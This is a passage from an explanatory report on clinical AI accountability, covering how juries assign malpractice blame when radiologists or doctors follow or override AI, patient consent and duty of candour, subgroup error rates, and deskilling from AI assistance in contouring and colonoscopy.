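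Whether the signer deserves blame depends on how much control they had. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (2026) argues that meaningful oversight requires the clinician to have enough information and opportunity to understand the decision, intervene and reverse it, not just to be present. A radiographer with five minutes to review 15 organs has 20 seconds for each. An explanation gives them more control if it leads them straight to the misplaced spinal cord contour. If it takes a minute to read, it doesn't, but an investigator could later point out that the warning was on the screen. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely control.

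Departments can reduce this problem by changing the order of work. In *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare*, Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 clinical stakeholders about AI that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. The researchers recommend building AI into existing safety checks instead of treating it as something separate to verify. In radiotherapy, a second program could examine the contours after the dosimetrist has finished and hold up planning if the spinal cord contour looks wrong, so the dosimetrist would no longer be the last safeguard.

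### How jurors and the public assign blame

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors and read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, the AI had also missed the abnormality in some versions and had found it in others. Some jurors also learned the AI's error rate, for example that half of its alarms were false.

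Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had made the same mistake, and that learning the AI's error rates also reduced blame. The error rates describe the model as a whole, so they helped the radiologist's defence without any explanation of the particular scan.

In the same group's next experiment, published in March 2026, 282 participants considered a case in which a radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's result. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the result. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so a department could reduce its legal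 risk by adding a second reading even if it caught no more errors.

Treatment advice produced a similar pattern. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The table shows each group's average rating of how reasonable the decision was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

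| Dose the doctor gave | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Non-standard, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability need not deter doctors from using AI. Liability might still deter them from overriding the AI, since every group gave the lowest rating to the doctor who departed from both standard care and the AI. The differences are small, and even the lowest average rating is above the midpoint of 4. The researchers did not vary the explanation or include a doctor who worked without AI.

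These results suggest that a reviewer who accepts a wrong contour may face less blame than one who changes a correct contour to a wrong one. That would encourage over-reliance. However, real colleagues may be less harsh. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (2026), NHS radiologists worried about liability before using AI for chest X-rays, but soon became comfortable overriding it.

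Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes a study in which people held the hospital less responsible for harm if the physician had combined the AI's input with an independent assessment. In contour review, by contrast, the AI usually produces a draft that a person then checks.

### Whether responsibility makes clinicians more careful

Holding clinicians responsible could protect patients if it made them check more carefully. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 physicians in China. For each of ten written cases, the physicians made a diagnosis, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and rationale, and could revise their own diagnosis if the two disagreed.

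Physicians who read that they were fully responsible were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% in the control group. Those who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers were right 49.6% of the time, a fall that could be due to chance. Their confidence also matched their accuracy much less well. A fourth group, which received reminders of responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, was right 71.7% of the time.

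The last result is promising, but each group had only 24 physicians, and none of them faced a real patient or lawsuit. The reminders also appear only when the clinician disagrees with the AI, so a dosimetrist who hasn't noticed that the cord contour is wrong wouldn't see one.

The World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) sets out six principles, including autonomy, explainability, accountability and equity. It acknowledges that explainability may reduce accuracy, and it calls for ways to compensate people harmed by AI. Healthcare in Europe (2024) recommends that physicians record whether they followed the AI's advice. This record is more useful if it includes the reason, because "accepted" alone doesn't show that anyone checked the advice.

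### What to tell the patient

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. The test is easy to apply to AI, although the case did not concern it.

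For contouring, an oncologist might say, "Software makes a first drawing of your organs. Trained staff check and correct it before we plan your treatment. The software is less reliable in people with metal hips, so we'll check your drawing more closely." This model-level information is probably enough for consent because it covers the risk and what staff do about it. Hardly any patient would decide differently after seeing a saliency map.

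A dose recommendation needs more discussion. If the model suggests 54 Gy where the usual dose is 50 Gy, the oncologist should tell the patient that this departs from normal practice, how the extra dose might help or harm them, and how little the model has been tested. The oncologist also has to give their own reasons for following the recommendation.

*Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (2025) cites studies in which patients wanted to know about AI use and to consent to it, but notes that health systems have no template for telling them. Participants in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2021) also wanted to opt out and to dispute recommendations they thought were wrong.

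Consent alone doesn't provide this. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* points out that a right to refuse means little without a reasonable alternative. A department could offer hand-drawn organ contours to a patient who refuses AI, but a patient treated on an adaptive machine might have to switch to a different treatment. To challenge a dose, the patient needs the oncologist's reasons and access to a second opinion. An attribution chart might help the second oncologist, but only if it is faithful to the model.

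Patients also need an explanation if something goes wrong. In England, a statutory duty of candour requires healthcare organisations to tell patients about serious safety incidents, apologise and give the known facts. Ibrahim and Hudson argue that opaque AI can prevent a meaningful explanation. In their hypothetical case, software rates a woman as low risk for sepsis and staff postpone a senior review. Her beta-blocker had kept her heart rate down. The manufacturer refuses to reveal how the software weighed her symptoms.

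The hospital in this case could still tell her what the software predicted, how the drug may have distorted the prediction, and why the review came late, but not why the software discounted her confusion. Ibrahim and Hudson want explanations to cover the main inputs, the reasoning in medical terms and the system's known limits for similar patients. If staff had known those limits beforehand, they might have examined her sooner.

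### Whether an explanation can reveal unfairness

An explanation can expose a suspicious input. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues found that a readable model predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which improved their survival. A doctor who used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have endangered them. London responds that the prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision.

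A model can also perform worse for some patients without using any suspicious input. Suppose contouring software makes serious errors in 3% of patients without metal hips and 15% of those with them. If one patient in ten has a metal hip, the overall rate is 4.2%, which may look acceptable. Heatmaps could highlight the bladder in both groups without showing that serious errors are five times as common in patients with metal hips.

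To find this difference, researchers have to measure errors separately in each group. By the sample-size formula used for planted errors, they would need about 85 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. To include 85 patients with implants, they would need around 850 consecutive patients, so smaller departments would have to pool their data or deliberately select more patients with implants. The same applies to groups defined by sex, ethnicity or body size. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, include subgroup analysis and monitoring after deployment among the requirements for clinical use.

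Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that AI explanations may be biased, but reply that human explanations often are too, and that developers can reduce the problem. The experiment with deliberately biased models showed that even an accurate explanation may not protect patients.

### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers need to know where an organ's edge should be before they can recognise a wrong contour. Staff learned this by drawing organs by hand, which they now do much less. Experienced clinicians may lose the skill, and trainees may never acquire it.

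The clearest warning comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on live video. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres had performed without AI. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

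The endoscopists may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. But the study was observational, and changes in patients or workload could also explain some of the fall. It covered only a few months, so it can't show whether the loss lasts.

Contouring is different because reviewers still look at the whole organ and correct the line. This may preserve some skill, though in the bladder cancer study the less experienced physicians left more of the draft's error uncorrected. If trainees learn mainly by correcting drafts, they may also learn to accept the software's usual mistakes.

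A department could check its staff's contouring skills by asking them to draw a few cases by hand each year and comparing the results with reference contours. If ten reviewers each drew two patients' organs at two hours per patient, this would take 40 hours a year. The exercise would also keep them in practice for days when the software fails. Explanations might help with teaching, for instance by showing which contouring convention the software follows, but trainees still need to practise finding the edges of organs themselves.

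### Duties that need more than an explanation

| Duty | What an explanation can contribute | What else the duty requires |
|---|---|---|
| Give reasons for a treatment | The main inputs behind the advice, if it is faithful | Evidence from trials and the clinician's own judgement |
| Catch a wrong contour | The location of a likely error | Enough staff, time and skill to check it |
| Obtain consent | Usually little | Known risks, alternatives and accuracy in similar patients |
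| Account for harm | Clues to what misled the software | Saved drafts, software versions and records of edits |
| Treat groups of patients fairly | Signs of a suspicious input | Error rates for each group |
| Maintain skill | Some teaching material | Regular practice without AI, with feedback |

Hospitals have the most influence over these requirements before they buy a system. A contract can require the manufacturer to report known weaknesses, keep old software versions available and help investigate serious errors. With such a contract, the hospital in Ibrahim and Hudson's case could have rerun the software with a higher heart rate and told the patient whether the beta-blocker had changed its prediction.
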